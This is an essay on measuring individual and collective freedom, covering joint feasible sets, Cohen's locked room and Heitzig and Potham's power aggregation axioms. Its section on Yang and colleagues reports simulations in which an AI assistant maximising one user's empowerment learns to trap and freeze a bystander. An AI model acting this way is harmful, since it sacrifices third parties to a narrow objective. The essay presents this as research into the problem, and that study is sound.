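In the row where Ana has the keys to the only car, the lower bound is 1.58 bits on the logarithmic scale, the joint set scores 2.81 bits, and the upper bound is 3.17 bits. The joint set falls 0.36 bits short of the upper bound because some of the couple's options conflict. It exceeds the lower bound by 1.22 bits because they can agree on trips that Ben cannot secure alone. The couple therefore have more freedom together than separately if we add up what each can guarantee alone, but less if we add up what each can get with the other's help.

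### What separate groups can ensure together

The lower bound is a special case of the condition, familiar from *Beyond Ability*, that separate groups can together guarantee whatever each can guarantee separately. Pauly made it an axiom of his coalition logic, and Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, states it as

(⟨*C*⟩*φ* ∧ ⟨*D*⟩*ψ*) → ⟨*C* ∪ *D*⟩(*φ* ∧ *ψ*), if *C* and *D* have no members in common.

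Here ⟨*C*⟩*φ* means that group *C* can ensure that *φ* is true, whatever everyone else does.

Wang's proof uses the same idea as the proof of the lower bound. Suppose *C* takes the action that ensures *φ* while *D* takes the action that ensures *ψ*. The groups share no members, so nobody has to do two things at once. Whatever the remaining people do, *C*'s action makes *φ* true and *D*'s action makes *ψ* true. The lower bound for any number of people follows by starting with one person's guaranteed option and adding the others one at a time.

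The condition that the groups share no members is essential. With her own car, Ana can ensure that she is in town and can ensure that she is at the coast, but she cannot ensure both.

Inability does not combine in this way. Ana and Ben's broadband connection needs both their signatures, so neither can get it alone, but together they can. In Wang's version of this counterexample, two people each choose *a* or *b*, and a result occurs if and only if both choose *a*. Neither can ensure the result alone, because the other might choose *b*, but together they can.

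The proof for ability fails here because it relies on an action that a person can still take as part of a larger group. An inability provides no such action, since it means only that for everything Ana might do, other people have some response that stops her. If Ben was the one who could have stopped her and he now joins her, he can choose not to stop her.

If two groups together cannot ensure a result, neither can ensure it alone, because any action available to either group is also available to the combined group. If a group that includes everyone cannot ensure a result, no combination of actions leads to it. With one car, "Ana at the coast, Ben in town" is impossible in this sense, so it lies outside the joint feasible set.

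One person's inability to ensure a result doesn't give another person the power to prevent it. If Ana and Ben each have a car and leave at the same moment, Ana cannot ensure that they end up in the same place. But Ben cannot ensure that they end up apart either, because Ana may happen to choose his destination. So a list of what each person cannot do doesn't show who controls the result.

### Cohen's locked room

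In 1983 the philosopher G. A. Cohen described ten people in a locked room with a single heavy key. Anyone can pick up the key and leave, but the door then closes and nobody else can ever get out. Nobody tries to leave, so each person seems free to do so, as long as the others do not use the same freedom. Cohen concluded that they are individually free but collectively unfree.

Each person can leave or stay, so the individual option sets allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Only 11 of these are possible, because either everyone stays or one of the ten leaves. The lower bound is 1, since each person can guarantee staying but nobody can guarantee reaching the door first. If the door stayed open, all three numbers would be 1,024. Closing it behind the first person reduces the joint set from 10 bits to about 3.5 without removing anything from the individual option sets. With a hundred people, it would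 reduce the joint set from 100 bits to about 6.7.

Cohen applied the example to capitalism. He thought that each worker was free to leave the working class, because there were more ways out than workers trying to take them, but that the workers could not all leave. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) defended the claim about individual workers against George Brenkert. Ehring (2020) explains in *Are Workers Forced to Work?* that the claim that workers are forced to sell their labour is ambiguous on Cohen's analysis, because it can be false of each worker individually but true of the workers as a group.

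Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, wants to explain what is wrong with the locked room without appealing to collective unfreedom. He holds that a society's freedom is an aggregate of its members' individual freedom, because freedom is valuable for individuals. He also thinks anyone who counts the freedom of groups has to decide which groups matter, since a person may belong to a class and a religious community, but also to the group of everyone who shares her surname.

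The joint feasible set largely avoids this difficulty over groups, because there is one set for the whole society and nobody has to choose among the groups within it. On the logarithmic scale, including strangers who don't affect each other adds only the bits they would have had anyway. Schmidt's point about value is harder to answer, since we can't tell from a fall from 10 bits to 3.5 which of the ten people has a complaint, or what it is.

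One way to give each of them a complaint is to require that freedoms be compossible, meaning that a person is free to do something only if they could still do it when everyone else did it too. Under this requirement, nobody in the locked room is free to leave. Schmidt rejects this solution because of an example by John Gray. A telephone system cannot serve most of its subscribers at once, but we don't usually think that this makes them unfree.

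The joint count handles Gray's example better. If a hundred people share an exchange with ten lines, about 19 trillion combinations of callers are possible, or 44 bits. Without telephones they would have 0 bits, and with a line each, 100. By this measure the exchange is a large gain, whereas under the compossibility test nobody is free to call. But the joint count does not distinguish harmless shortages from harmful ones. A hundred people with ten chairs also have 44 bits, whether they are at Basu's party or on his train.

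Matthew Kramer still looks at individual freedom, but he considers which freedoms a person can exercise together and how valuable they are. A person in the open room can leave without trapping anyone, while a person in the locked room can leave only by trapping nine others, which is a worse option. Schmidt thinks this explains only half the problem. He imagines the other nine are criminals who, if trapped, would serve exactly the sentences they deserve, while you are innocent and would be locked up for life. You also have to wait two hours before leaving. Leaving would then do no wrong, so the option is not worse in Kramer's sense, but for two hours your liberty depends entirely on whether the others stay.

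Schmidt's own answer comes from republicanism, the view that people are unfree if others have uncontrolled power over them, even if nobody uses that power. Any of the other prisoners could take away nearly all your freedoms by walking out, and you couldn't stop them once they had left or hold them to account. Your only defence is to leave first, which would imprison everyone else. Telephone subscribers do not dominate each other in this way, because they could block your call only if many of them acted together, and the system gives everyone more options.

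This identifies what each prisoner could complain about, which the joint count does not, but it doesn't apply to every conflict between options. Suppose Ana and Ben share a car, and a coin toss settles who gets it whenever they disagree. Neither has uncontrolled power over the other, but they still cannot take separate trips. Someone who counts only individual freedom can record this loss as a lower chance for each of them of getting where they want to go.

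Heitzig and Potham's score works in this way, so a prisoner's score in the locked room depends heavily on what the others are predicted to do. Suppose each prisoner has two possible goals, to be outside or to be inside. If the model predicts that the others will stay, a prisoner can attain either goal for sure and scores 1 bit, as in an open room. If each of the other nine instead has an even chance of wanting to leave, and everyone who wants to leave is equally likely to reach the key first, the prisoner's chance of getting out is about 0.2. At *ζ* = 2, the score falls to about 0.06 bits. The number of joint outcomes is 11 in both cases.

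Even with accurate forecasts, individual scores don't show whether people succeed together or separately. In the earlier storm example, sharing one storm made it more likely that Ana and Ben would both reach their goals, but it didn't change either one's chances. For Schmidt, this difference should not matter unless it affects what Ana or Ben is free to do. Someone who thinks it matters in itself is making the egalitarian objection to Harsanyi's Pareto condition, but about freedom instead of utility.

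Schmidt does not extend his solution to the working class, because one worker who moves up does not usually trap the rest, and employers dominate workers more than workers dominate each other. He instead uses individual differences to explain why workers are less free than the bourgeoisie, without appealing to collective unfreedom. Ian Carter had argued that moving up takes so much work and austerity that a worker can exercise fewer other freedoms at the same time, and that workers are less likely to succeed in moving up than the better-off are to stay where they are. Schmidt adds that workers who try to move up depend on universities, lenders and employers whose decisions they do not control. These points do not contradict Cohen's observation that there is not enough room for everyone to leave the working class.

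### Is freedom only redistributed?

Replacing the lock on Cohen's door would seem to give the ten people more freedom overall, but Hillel Steiner denies that a society can gain freedom this way. In *An Essay on Rights*, he treats freedom as the possession of physical things, including things a person would possess if they chose to act. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), an essay on a personal blog, summarises the argument. If I am free to do something, I have the physical things it requires. Other people therefore lack those things, so my freedom implies that they are unfree. On this view, a change in the law can move freedom from one person to another but cannot create any.

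The claim is exactly true in a simple case. Suppose Ana and Ben divide four tools between them, and the owner of each tool decides whether to use it today. Someone with *k* tools then has 2ᵏ guaranteed options, or *k* bits. If they own two tools each, they have 2 bits each, and if Ana owns all four, she has 4 bits and Ben has none. The total is 4 bits however they divide the tools. (The raw counts don't have this property, because two people with 4 options each have 8 in total, while one with 16 and one with 1 have 17.)

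This result depends on each tool having exactly one owner and being usable whatever happens to the other tools. The shared car violates the first condition when it stays in the garage after a disagreement, because neither Ana nor Ben then controls it. If they instead give Ana the keys, she goes from one guaranteed option to three while Ben still has one, so their total rises from 0 to 1.58 bits.

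Steiner's defender could reply that Ben has lost something, because under the old rule he could keep Ana away from the coast by naming the town. Ben did lose that power, but the total stays constant only if we count it as a freedom worth exactly as much as the trips Ana gains. Similarly, in the locked room, a defender would have to find a loss of freedom, perhaps the gaoler's, that exactly matches what the ten people gain from an open door.

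Cooperation is also hard to describe as redistribution. Schmidt mentions a man who is free to skate in formation only if others join him, and the telephone system likewise gives each subscriber options that depend on others taking part. He does not present these examples as replies to Steiner, but they count against Steiner's claim. Skating in formation gives each skater something to do that none could do alone. One could object that ice is scarce and that nobody else can use the team's part of the rink, but the formation need not use more ice if the same people would have been skating anyway.

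A theorem about games might seem to support Steiner. In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Alex Turner supervised, asked when one player's gain in power comes at the expense of others. They wanted to understand when AI systems would take power away from people. A player's power is defined as the highest expected reward they could get by choosing their best action, given how the others behave, averaged over the goals they might turn out to have:

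power of player *i* = E[max over *i*'s actions of *i*'s expected reward].

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Chance gives each player a type, which determines their goal, and everyone knows the probabilities.
- The players choose their actions independently, without seeing what the others do.
- For every combination of types and actions, the players' rewards add up to the same constant *c*.

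The players' powers then add up to at least *c*. They add up to exactly *c* if and only if the players' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies for every goal that player might have.

The best reward a player could get is at least as high as the reward their actual strategy gives them on average. The actual rewards add up to *c*, so the best ones must add up to at least *c*. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing their own strategy.

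Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between going to town and going to the coast. Ana gets 1 if they go to the same place, and Ben gets 1 if they don't, so *c* = 1. If both toss a coin, neither can do better than an even chance, so each has power ½. If both always go to town, Ana already gets 1, and Ben could get 1 by switching to the coast. Their powers then add up to 2, although they could never both get 1. The sum exceeds what is jointly achievable because it counts both Ben's missed opportunity and the reward Ana gets because he misses it. As players improve, this double counting disappears, and the total falls to *c*. Stavrianos admits that this decline in collective power seems unintuitive at first.

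The theorem gives Steiner little support because it assumes a constant total. It describes pure conflict, whereas Ana and Ben's total utility with one car ranges from 0 to 5. It also fixes the total only in equilibrium.

For the opposite case, in which all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspected that their powers add up to the sum of what each could get in the best case, but this is not true for every set of strategies. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 2 if they meet at the coast, 1 if they meet in town and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to town, neither can gain by switching alone, so their powers add up to 2. If they switch to the coast together, the total doubles to 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the total can vary even when each player responds as well as possible to the other.

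### Outcomes that nobody reaches

People may fail to change their plans together even when everyone would benefit. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben can each spend Sunday cleaning their flat or resting. If one of them cleans, this raises each person's utility by 2, but the effort lowers the cleaner's own utility by 3. The table lists Ana's utility first.

| | Ben cleans | Ben rests |
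|---|---|---|
| Ana cleans | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Ana rests | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

Ana is better off by 1 if she rests, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. If they care only about these utilities and cannot make a binding agreement, they both rest and each get 0, although both would prefer (1, 1).

The dependence between Ana and Ben shows up in these measures only if a profile includes how clean their flat is. If a profile lists only who cleans and who rests, each person has two options and can guarantee either, so the product of guaranteed options, the number of joint outcomes and the product of individual options are all 4. If the profile also includes how clean the flat is, each person has four individual options, from resting in a dirty flat to cleaning and having a spotless one. Neither can guarantee any of these, because the state of the flat always depends partly on the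 other person. The product of guaranteed options is then 0, the number of joint outcomes is still 4, and the product of individual options is 16.

It is less clear whether (1, 1) should count when we judge their situation. The maximised sum counts a total of 2 although they reach 0, much as Kaldor's test counts compensation that nobody pays. Counting only the outcomes that people actually reach would remove this defect, but it would no longer measure freedom. Nobody leaves Cohen's room whether or not the door would close behind them, so this rule would rank the locked room and the open one equally.

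A compromise is to count the outcomes that people would reach under the various goals they might have. The essay *Agency* does this by assuming an equilibrium for each combination of goals. Cleaning together then counts if Ana and Ben might both enjoy cleaning. But this approach still gives no credit for their ability to cooperate when neither enjoys cleaning, which is when an agreement would help them.

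Robert Sugden's criterion of opportunity addresses this case more directly. Sugden thinks that having more opportunity is good for a person, whatever that person turns out to want. He extends the idea to groups, whose members should be able to carry out together any feasible transaction they might all want. Applying this criterion doesn't require adding up Ana's and Ben's utilities or predicting their preferences.

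If Ana and Ben can sign an enforceable agreement to clean the flat, they have the opportunity to exchange her work for his. Without an agreement, whether they have this opportunity depends on what it means to be able to do something together. In one sense they have it and fail to use it, since nothing prevents them both from cleaning. In a stricter sense they lack it, because neither can make their own work conditional on the other's, which is the exchange they both want. The stricter reading seems better for judging institutions. The same four profiles are feasible with and without enforceable agreements, so an agreement changes neither the number of profiles nor the highest total utility, but it raises the couple's utilities from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

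Agreements can also harm people outside the group. Two shops that compete on price may face a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable agreement to keep prices high would let them escape it at their customers' expense. The criterion favours enforcing this agreement if we apply it only to the shopkeepers, but not if we include the customers, because they would not want to take part.

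## Trading one person's capabilities against another's

An agreement between two shops can help the shopkeepers and harm their customers. Most changes to a society likewise give some people more options and others fewer. To rank such changes, a social objective needs a rate of exchange between one person's capabilities and another's.

### Where the rate comes from

Sen doesn't supply a rule for trading one person's capabilities against another's. Baujard and Gilardone explain in *Sen is not a capability theorist* (2015) that a capability theory of justice would have to settle how to measure each person's capabilities and how to combine the results, for example by adding them up or by putting the worst-off first. Sen refuses to settle either question, and in a recorded conversation he thumped the table while denying that he is a capability theorist. Baujard and Gilardone interpret his refusal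 as a matter of principle, in keeping with his reliance on public reasoning.

There is also no natural unit for measuring capabilities. Suppose a clinic closes, so Ana can no longer see a doctor, and a college opens where Ben can train as a nurse. We could count Ana's loss and Ben's gain as one option each, but the count depends on how finely we describe what each of them can do.

A joint measure still fixes a rate of exchange between people's capabilities. Suppose Ana has 2 options, Ben has 1,000, and their options are independent, so they have 2,000 joint profiles. If Ana loses one option, 1,000 profiles remain, and Ben needs 2,000 options to bring the total back to 2,000. Doubling one person's options therefore offsets halving another's. This rate follows from counting every profile once, not from a judgment about what is fair to Ana.

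When options depend on each other, the rate also depends on which option a person loses. With one shared car, Ana stays home in three of the couple's seven profiles and goes to the coast in two, so the joint count falls by three if she loses the option of staying home and by two if she loses the option of going to the coast.

Other rules imply other rates. The table applies four of them to a change in which Ana goes from 2 options to 1 and Ben from 1,000 to 2,500. The last rule is *P*, the measure Heitzig and Potham use to combine the power of several people. Its parameter *ξ* is set to 1 here.

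| Rule | Ana 2, Ben 1,000 | Ana 1, Ben 2,500 | Options Ben needs to offset Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of options | 1,002 | 2,501 | 1,001 |
| Product of options | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Smallest number of options | 2 | 1 | no number is enough |
| *P* at *ξ* = 1 | about 1 bit | about 0 bits | no number is enough |

The change counts as an improvement under the sum and the product, but not under the minimum or *P*. All four rules use the same two numbers for each situation, so they differ only in how much one person's gain can offset the other's loss.

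One advantage of the product is that its ranking stays the same if we describe Ben's options 60 times as finely, because every product becomes 60 times as large. Nash's rule similarly ignores a change in one person's units. *P*'s ranking can change. Suppose Ana and Ben have 4 options each and a change would give them 3 and 8. *P* rises at *ξ* = 1. But if we split each of Ben's options into 60 variants, the change is from 4 and 240 to 3 and 480, and *P* falls, because Ben now seems so well off that his gain hardly matters. Anyone who uses *P* must therefore be able to say which of two people has more power. The product doesn't require this comparison, but for the same reason it cannot give priority to the person who has less.

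### How Heitzig and Potham combine people's power

Heitzig and Potham calculate *P* from each person's individual power *I*:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), with *ξ* > 0,

where the sum runs over people. Someone who can attain any of *n* goals for sure has *I* = log₂ *n*. At *ξ* = 1 their term in the sum is then 1/*n*, so for Ana and Ben the sum is 1/2 + 1/1,000 = 0.501 before the change and 1 + 1/2,500 = 1.0004 after it. A larger sum means a lower *P*. Once Ana has only one option, her term alone is 1, and Ben cannot make up for this because his own term can never fall below zero.

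The formula follows from nine axioms:

- P0, individualism: *P* depends only on individual power.
- P1, anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which level of power.
- P2, monotonicity: *P* varies continuously with each person's power and rises when anyone's power rises.
- P3, independence: if someone has the same power in two situations, that shared level doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
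- P4, disempowerment focus: adding a person whose power grows without limit leaves *P* unchanged in the limit.
- P5, delay invariance: multiplying everyone's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor below 1 doesn't change the ranking.
- P6, inequality aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises *P*, as long as the first doesn't end up below the second.
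- P7, limited trade-off: there are two levels of power, *x*₁ below *x*₂, such that if two people both have *x*₂ and one of them drops to *x*₁, no gain to the other can make *P* higher than before, when everyone else's power stays the same.
- P8, additivity for one person: if only one person exists and their situation consists of two parts that do not interact, *P* is the sum of its values for the parts.

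The first four axioms imply that *P* ranks situations by a sum *f*(*I*₁) + *f*(*I*₂) + … + *f*(*Iₙ*), where *f* is an increasing function. Heitzig and Potham derive this from a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. P4 then makes *f* the same for groups of every size and requires *f*(*x*) to approach 0 as *x* grows. An increasing function that approaches 0 must be negative everywhere, so each person subtracts from the sum, but subtracts less as they gain power.

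P5 restricts the shape of *f*. Multiplying all of a person's chances by the same factor lowers their individual power by a fixed number of bits, so the ranking must stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Up to constants, this leaves only three kinds of function: 2^(*ξx*), the straight line *x*, and −2^(−*ξx*). Heitzig and Potham use either P6 or P7 to select the third. The straight line fails P6 because moving a bit between people makes no difference, and it fails P7 because a large enough gain can offset any loss. The growing exponential fails P6 because it favours inequality, and it fails P7 because it also allows unlimited gains.

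Finally, P8 turns the sum into a logarithm, by the same argument used for independent options. For one person, *P* is *ξI*.

P6 and P7 are not needed, because P4 already excludes the straight line and the growing exponential, neither of which approaches a limit as power grows. Anyone who accepts P0 to P5 has therefore accepted both aversion to inequality and limits on trade-offs. Someone who finds this result too extreme can't avoid it by rejecting only P6 and P7, even though P4 sounds like a harmless remark about adding a very powerful person. The sum and the product of options, both put on a logarithmic scale, satisfy every axiom except P4, P6 and P7. The minimum fails P2, since it doesn't rise when only the better-off person gains.

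Inequality aversion is also stronger than it may sound, because it applies to bits rather than to the number of options. Suppose Ben's options fall from 1,000 to 500 while Ana's rise from 2 to 4. This transfers one bit from Ben to Ana, so P6 requires *P* to rise, although the total number of options falls from 1,002 to 504.

P7 specifies only that some losses cannot be compensated, and the formula determines which ones. If two people have equal power and one loses 1/*ξ* bits or more, no gain to the other can offset the loss. At *ξ* = 1, this threshold is half of one's options. For example, if Ana and Ben have 4 options each and Ana drops to 3, Ben needs more than 6 to compensate. If she drops to 2, even a million options for Ben would not be enough.

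### Why the parts no longer add up

P8 applies only to one person, and an example shows why additivity fails for several people. Suppose someone can choose between two activities in the morning and someone has another such choice in the afternoon. The table gives *P* at *ξ* = 1.

| Who has the choices | Morning | Afternoon | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana in the morning, Ben in the afternoon | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
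| Ana both times | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.32 |

By anonymity, the afternoon score is the same whether Ana or Ben has the choice. If the morning and afternoon scores added up to the day's score, the two arrangements would be equally good. But aversion to inequality requires the day scores to differ, because one arrangement gives each person one bit, while the other gives Ana two and Ben none. Heitzig and Potham attribute this failure of additivity to delay invariance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sum of everyone's bits, which isn't averse to inequality, also satisfies delay invariance and is additive.

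A city that wanted to maximise *P* could therefore not let separate departments maximise it for transport, housing and schools, because each department would need to know how the same people fared in the other two areas.

Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of giving every group its own collective power would make the measure depend on the joint feasible set again. Suppose we extend the formula directly at *ξ* = 1 to Ana, Ben and the couple, and Ana and Ben each score as having three options with or without the second car. The sum is then 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 with two cars and 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/7 with one. *P* falls from 0.36 to 0.30, so the measure reflects the loss of the second car. But including the couple would hardly affect the trade between Ana's 2 options and Ben's 1,000, because the couple's collective power is large in both situations and large powers contribute little to *P*. The number of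 groups is also a problem, since 20 people form more than a million.

### Taking someone's last choice

A person with a single bit has a choice between two things. According to Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1, if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1, then raising *k* other people from one bit each, no matter how far, cannot make up for taking away one person's only bit.

At *ξ* = 2 the limit is three others. Four people with one bit each have terms of 1/4, which add up to 1. If Ana loses her bit, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however much the other three gain. The limit is one other person at *ξ* = 1, seven at *ξ* = 3, and 1,023 at *ξ* = 10.

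The protection weakens quickly as the number of others grows beyond that. With four others at *ξ* = 2, the terms add up to 5/4 at the start. Taking Ana's bit is an improvement if each of the others ends up with more than two bits, for example by having five options instead of two. If a million others start with one bit each, a gain of about two millionths of a bit for each of them is enough to outweigh Ana's loss.

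So *P* doesn't give Ana a right to her last choice. It protects her from a few people who are as badly off as she is, and from a larger number who are already powerful. That is a defensible way to set priorities, but the interests of enough equally weak people can still outweigh hers.

### Rules that forbid some trades

Nussbaum, by contrast, lists ten central capabilities. Every person is entitled to them as a matter of justice, as Robeyns explains in *Critiques and Debates*. Nussbaum wants a society to bring each person up to a threshold in each capability. If the threshold were two options, Ana's fall from 2 to 1 would be unjust no matter how much Ben gained or how many others gained with him.

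Thresholds also restrict trades within one person's life, since a wide choice of washing powder cannot make up for being unable to vote. However, someone has to defend the list of capabilities that have thresholds.

A threshold gives little guidance on trades above it, and when a society cannot bring everyone up to it, a further rule is needed for choosing whom to help. Suppose the threshold is four options, Ana has one and Ben has three, and there are resources to give either Ana two more options or Ben one more. Helping Ben would leave fewer people below the threshold, but helping Ana would reduce the total shortfall by more. Both aims fit the idea that everyone should reach the threshold.

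Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. They cite Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), whose *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* models a system of rights as game forms and lets people rank pairs of a social outcome and the mechanism that produces it. For example, Ana may prefer a day in town that she could have refused to the same day in town on Ben's orders. Suzumura later identified conditions under which a society that ranks such pairs will choose a minimally libertarian assignment of rights. This literature began with a condition from Sen's 1970 work that gives each person the final say over at least one pair of alternatives, which is a one-bit choice.

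This gives a reason to care especially about the last bit, but a right of this kind corresponds only loosely to *P*. The right holds however many people are on the other side. It also concerns what a person may decide, whereas individual power depends on predictions of what others will do, as in Cohen's locked room.

### Equal and common opportunities

Another family of rules ranks opportunity profiles, which list the set of options open to each person. Laurence Kranich's *Equitable opportunities* compares these profiles for fairness. For two people, one of its rankings depends only on the difference between their numbers of options. If one person goes from 2 options to 1 while the other goes from 1,000 to 2,500, the gap widens from 998 to 2,499, so the new profile is less equitable.

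So far this measure agrees with *P*. But leaving Ana and Ben with one option each closes the gap completely, so the measure ranks that result as the most equitable. This may be right as a description of fairness, but using the measure as a social objective would call for destroying 999 of Ben's options and one of Ana's. *P*'s monotonicity axiom rules that out.

Later papers refine the comparison. *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (Ok and Kranich, 1995) applies standard tools from research on income to opportunities, such as the principle that a transfer from someone with more to someone with less reduces inequality. *Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments* (Kranich, 1995) extends the approach to options that vary continuously, and gives conditions under which a numerical function can describe how large the inequality is and who has the advantage. *The distribution of opportunities*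 (Kranich) finds that certain principles require that nobody envy another person's opportunities.

Another approach starts with the options available to every member of society. In *Ranking Social Decisions Without Individual Preferences On The Basis Of Opportunities* (1995), Carmen Herrero, Iñigo Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Jorge Nieto study rules that first count these common options and use further criteria only when the count doesn't settle the ranking. They returned to the idea in *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (1998).

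These rules depend on which options people have as well as how many. If Ben also has both of Ana's options, they have two options in common before the change and one after it, so the change is for the worse. If Ben has none of Ana's options, they have none in common before or after the change, and the comparison depends on the further criteria.

Wherever the first criterion applies, no gain to others can make up for one person's loss of an option that everyone had. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 50 options open to everyone. A new railway would give all but one resident hundreds of new destinations, but it would close a footpath that this one person used. If everyone else can still make the trip by train, the number of common options falls to 49, and the rule ranks the town as worse off however many destinations the others gain. Unlike *P*, the rule treats the loss of one option out of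 50 as severely as the loss of one out of two.

Ricardo Arlegi and Jorge Nieto consider both ideas in *Equality of opportunities* (1998), using the number of options people have in common and the difference in the sizes of their option sets. They show that, under certain conditions, conflicts between these two numbers can be settled only by giving one of them strict priority. This suggests that a compromise between common opportunities and equal numbers of options is harder to justify by axioms than it looks.

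Alcalde Unzu and Ballester Oyarzun (2012), in *Ranking opportunity profiles through dependent evaluation of policies*, object that most rankings in this literature judge a policy by the changes it makes, regardless of where people started. The total of everyone's bits has this feature, because it rises by one when Ben's options double, whether he started with 2 or 2,000. The effect on *P* is very different in the two cases.

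All of these rankings start from separate option sets, so none of them can detect the loss of Ana and Ben's second car.

### Does strong protection waste large gains?

Suppose a million people have 2,048 options each and Ana has two. At *ξ* = 2, no increase in the others' options could make up for Ana losing one of hers. Their terms add up to 0.24, so even reducing those terms to zero would lower the sum by less than the 0.75 that Ana's loss adds. This would be hard to accept if the gain to the others were a cure for a common disease.

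The same priority can also direct nearly all help to someone who gains very little from it. At *ξ* = 1, raising Ana from no power to a tenth of a bit reduces the sum by 0.067, while doubling the options of a hundred people who have 1,000 options each reduces it by only 0.05.

People might even choose the risk themselves. Suppose everyone in a city of a million has 2,048 options, and a project would double this for all but one person, chosen at random, who would be left with a single option. Someone who cares about their own expected number of bits would accept, since the project raises it from 11 to almost 12. People take comparable risks when they drive to work. Yet at *ξ* = 2, *P* falls from about 2.1 to about −0.1, because someone is certain to be left with a single option.

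One reply is that the people who gain should share with the loser. In the city, the project raises *P* if the loser keeps just three options. This is very little compensation, but unlike Kaldor's test, *P* requires that the loser actually receive it. The rule therefore forgoes a large gain only when the beneficiaries cannot restore even a small part of what the loser had, as with death or permanent imprisonment, and many people would want strong protection in those cases anyway. The reply is weaker when only cost or bad administration prevents compensation, since the rule would still block the project.

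Heitzig and Potham expect a system that follows their objective to divide a resource equally between two people if each person's power rises in proportion to their share. If there are ten units and each adds one bit of power, an equal split gives *P* = 4 at *ξ* = 1, while a split of nine and one gives about 1. An equal split is no longer best when small amounts are useless. If a machine gives its owner ten bits and half a machine gives nothing, *P* is higher when one person gets the whole machine.

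Another reply is to lower *ξ*, which Heitzig and Potham treat as a normative choice. When a million people have 2,048 options each, no gain to them can justify taking Ana's last choice at *ξ* = 2, but three more options for each of them are enough at *ξ* = 1. The axioms allow both verdicts because they require only that *ξ* is above zero. For a fixed group of people, the ranking approaches ranking by the product as *ξ* approaches zero, and ranking by the minimum as *ξ* grows without limit.

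*How to Take Rights Seriously* (Long and Martinet, 2016) offers a way to keep rights while accounting for the welfare lost by granting them. It defines minimal rights as floors or ceilings on measurable indicators, guaranteed to every generation. A society chooses the levels of these thresholds by considering how much welfare it would forgo to grant them. Long and Martinet apply this approach to an economy that lives on an exhaustible resource. A right that would require forgoing a lot of welfare can be set at a modest level and still hold without exception. Under this approach, the city would decide how many options to guarantee everyone, given the welfare it would forgo, before deciding on any project. That decision requires a measure of welfare to compare with rights, so part of the original problem returns at this earlier stage.

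### Helping one person at another's expense

An objective that counts only one person's capabilities gives no weight to everyone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests the effect of such an objective in simulations where an AI assistant tries to increase a user's options while a bystander shares the space.

The simulations take place on small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching a goal, and one can succeed without the other failing. Both are agents that learned to pursue their goals while the assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues then fixed the two agents' behaviour and trained the assistant, which was not given either goal. Its objective was one of four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the variance of where the user might end up, the number of states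 the user could reach, and the entropy of those states. The baseline was an assistant that kept acting at random.

The experiments used four main grids. In one, the assistant could push and pull adjacent boxes, and in another it could only push them. In a third, it had no body and could move any box. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. The assistant disempowered the bystander in every grid under all four objectives, and the effects were statistically significant. When it could freeze the bystander, it learned to do so more and more often, although its objective didn't mention the bystander.

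In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a corridor, which shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without moving the box, so even a very small weight on the bystander's options would have been a reason to do that instead.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of this grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, which kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. All the versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, with the user trapped in a corner and a corridor that only one could pass at a time. The result therefore held for almost all the placements tested, but the 96% rate doesn't estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders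 in a home or a hospital. Yang and colleagues say that the effect requires a bottleneck.

They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This sets the rate of exchange at one bit for one bit, as the product of options does. In the 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the results were as follows:

- The bystander's empowerment rose during training in about half of the layouts. The main text gives 52%, while the appendix counts 51 of 106, or 48%.
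- Where it rose, it ended 2.08% above the level under a random assistant. In the remaining layouts it ended 0.59% below that level, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- Compared with the assistant that served only the user, the bystander's reward was higher and the user's was lower, both with *p* < 0.001.

The *p*-values show that the user's loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. In the original grid, both people still had more empowerment and more reward under the joint objective than under a random assistant, so the user kept some of the benefit of the assistant's help.

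Yang and colleagues regard the user's loss as a problem because the assistant is there to help the user. Someone judging the whole group would ask whether the bystander gained more than the user lost, and weighting them equally is only one way to answer. *P* would give more weight to whichever of them had less power at the time. In these grids that would at first be the trapped user, but the bystander's weight would grow if the assistant began to close the corridor. The experiments didn't include an objective like this.

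### Adding a person

So far the number of people has stayed the same. Suppose someone with 3 independent options joins Ana, who has 2, and Ben, who has 1,000.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of options | 1,002 | 1,005 |
| Product of options | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Smallest number of options | 2 | 2 |
| *P* at *ξ* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The newcomer triples the product but lowers *P*, although nobody's options have changed. Every new person adds a positive term to the sum inside *P*, so *P* falls unless the newcomer's power is infinite. For *n* people with equal power *I*, *P* equals *ξI* − log₂ *n*. Adding a second person as powerful as the first lowers *P* by one bit, and *P* is about 3.3 bits lower for ten equally powerful people than for one of them alone. At *ξ* = 1, everyone's options would have to double to offset a doubling of the population.

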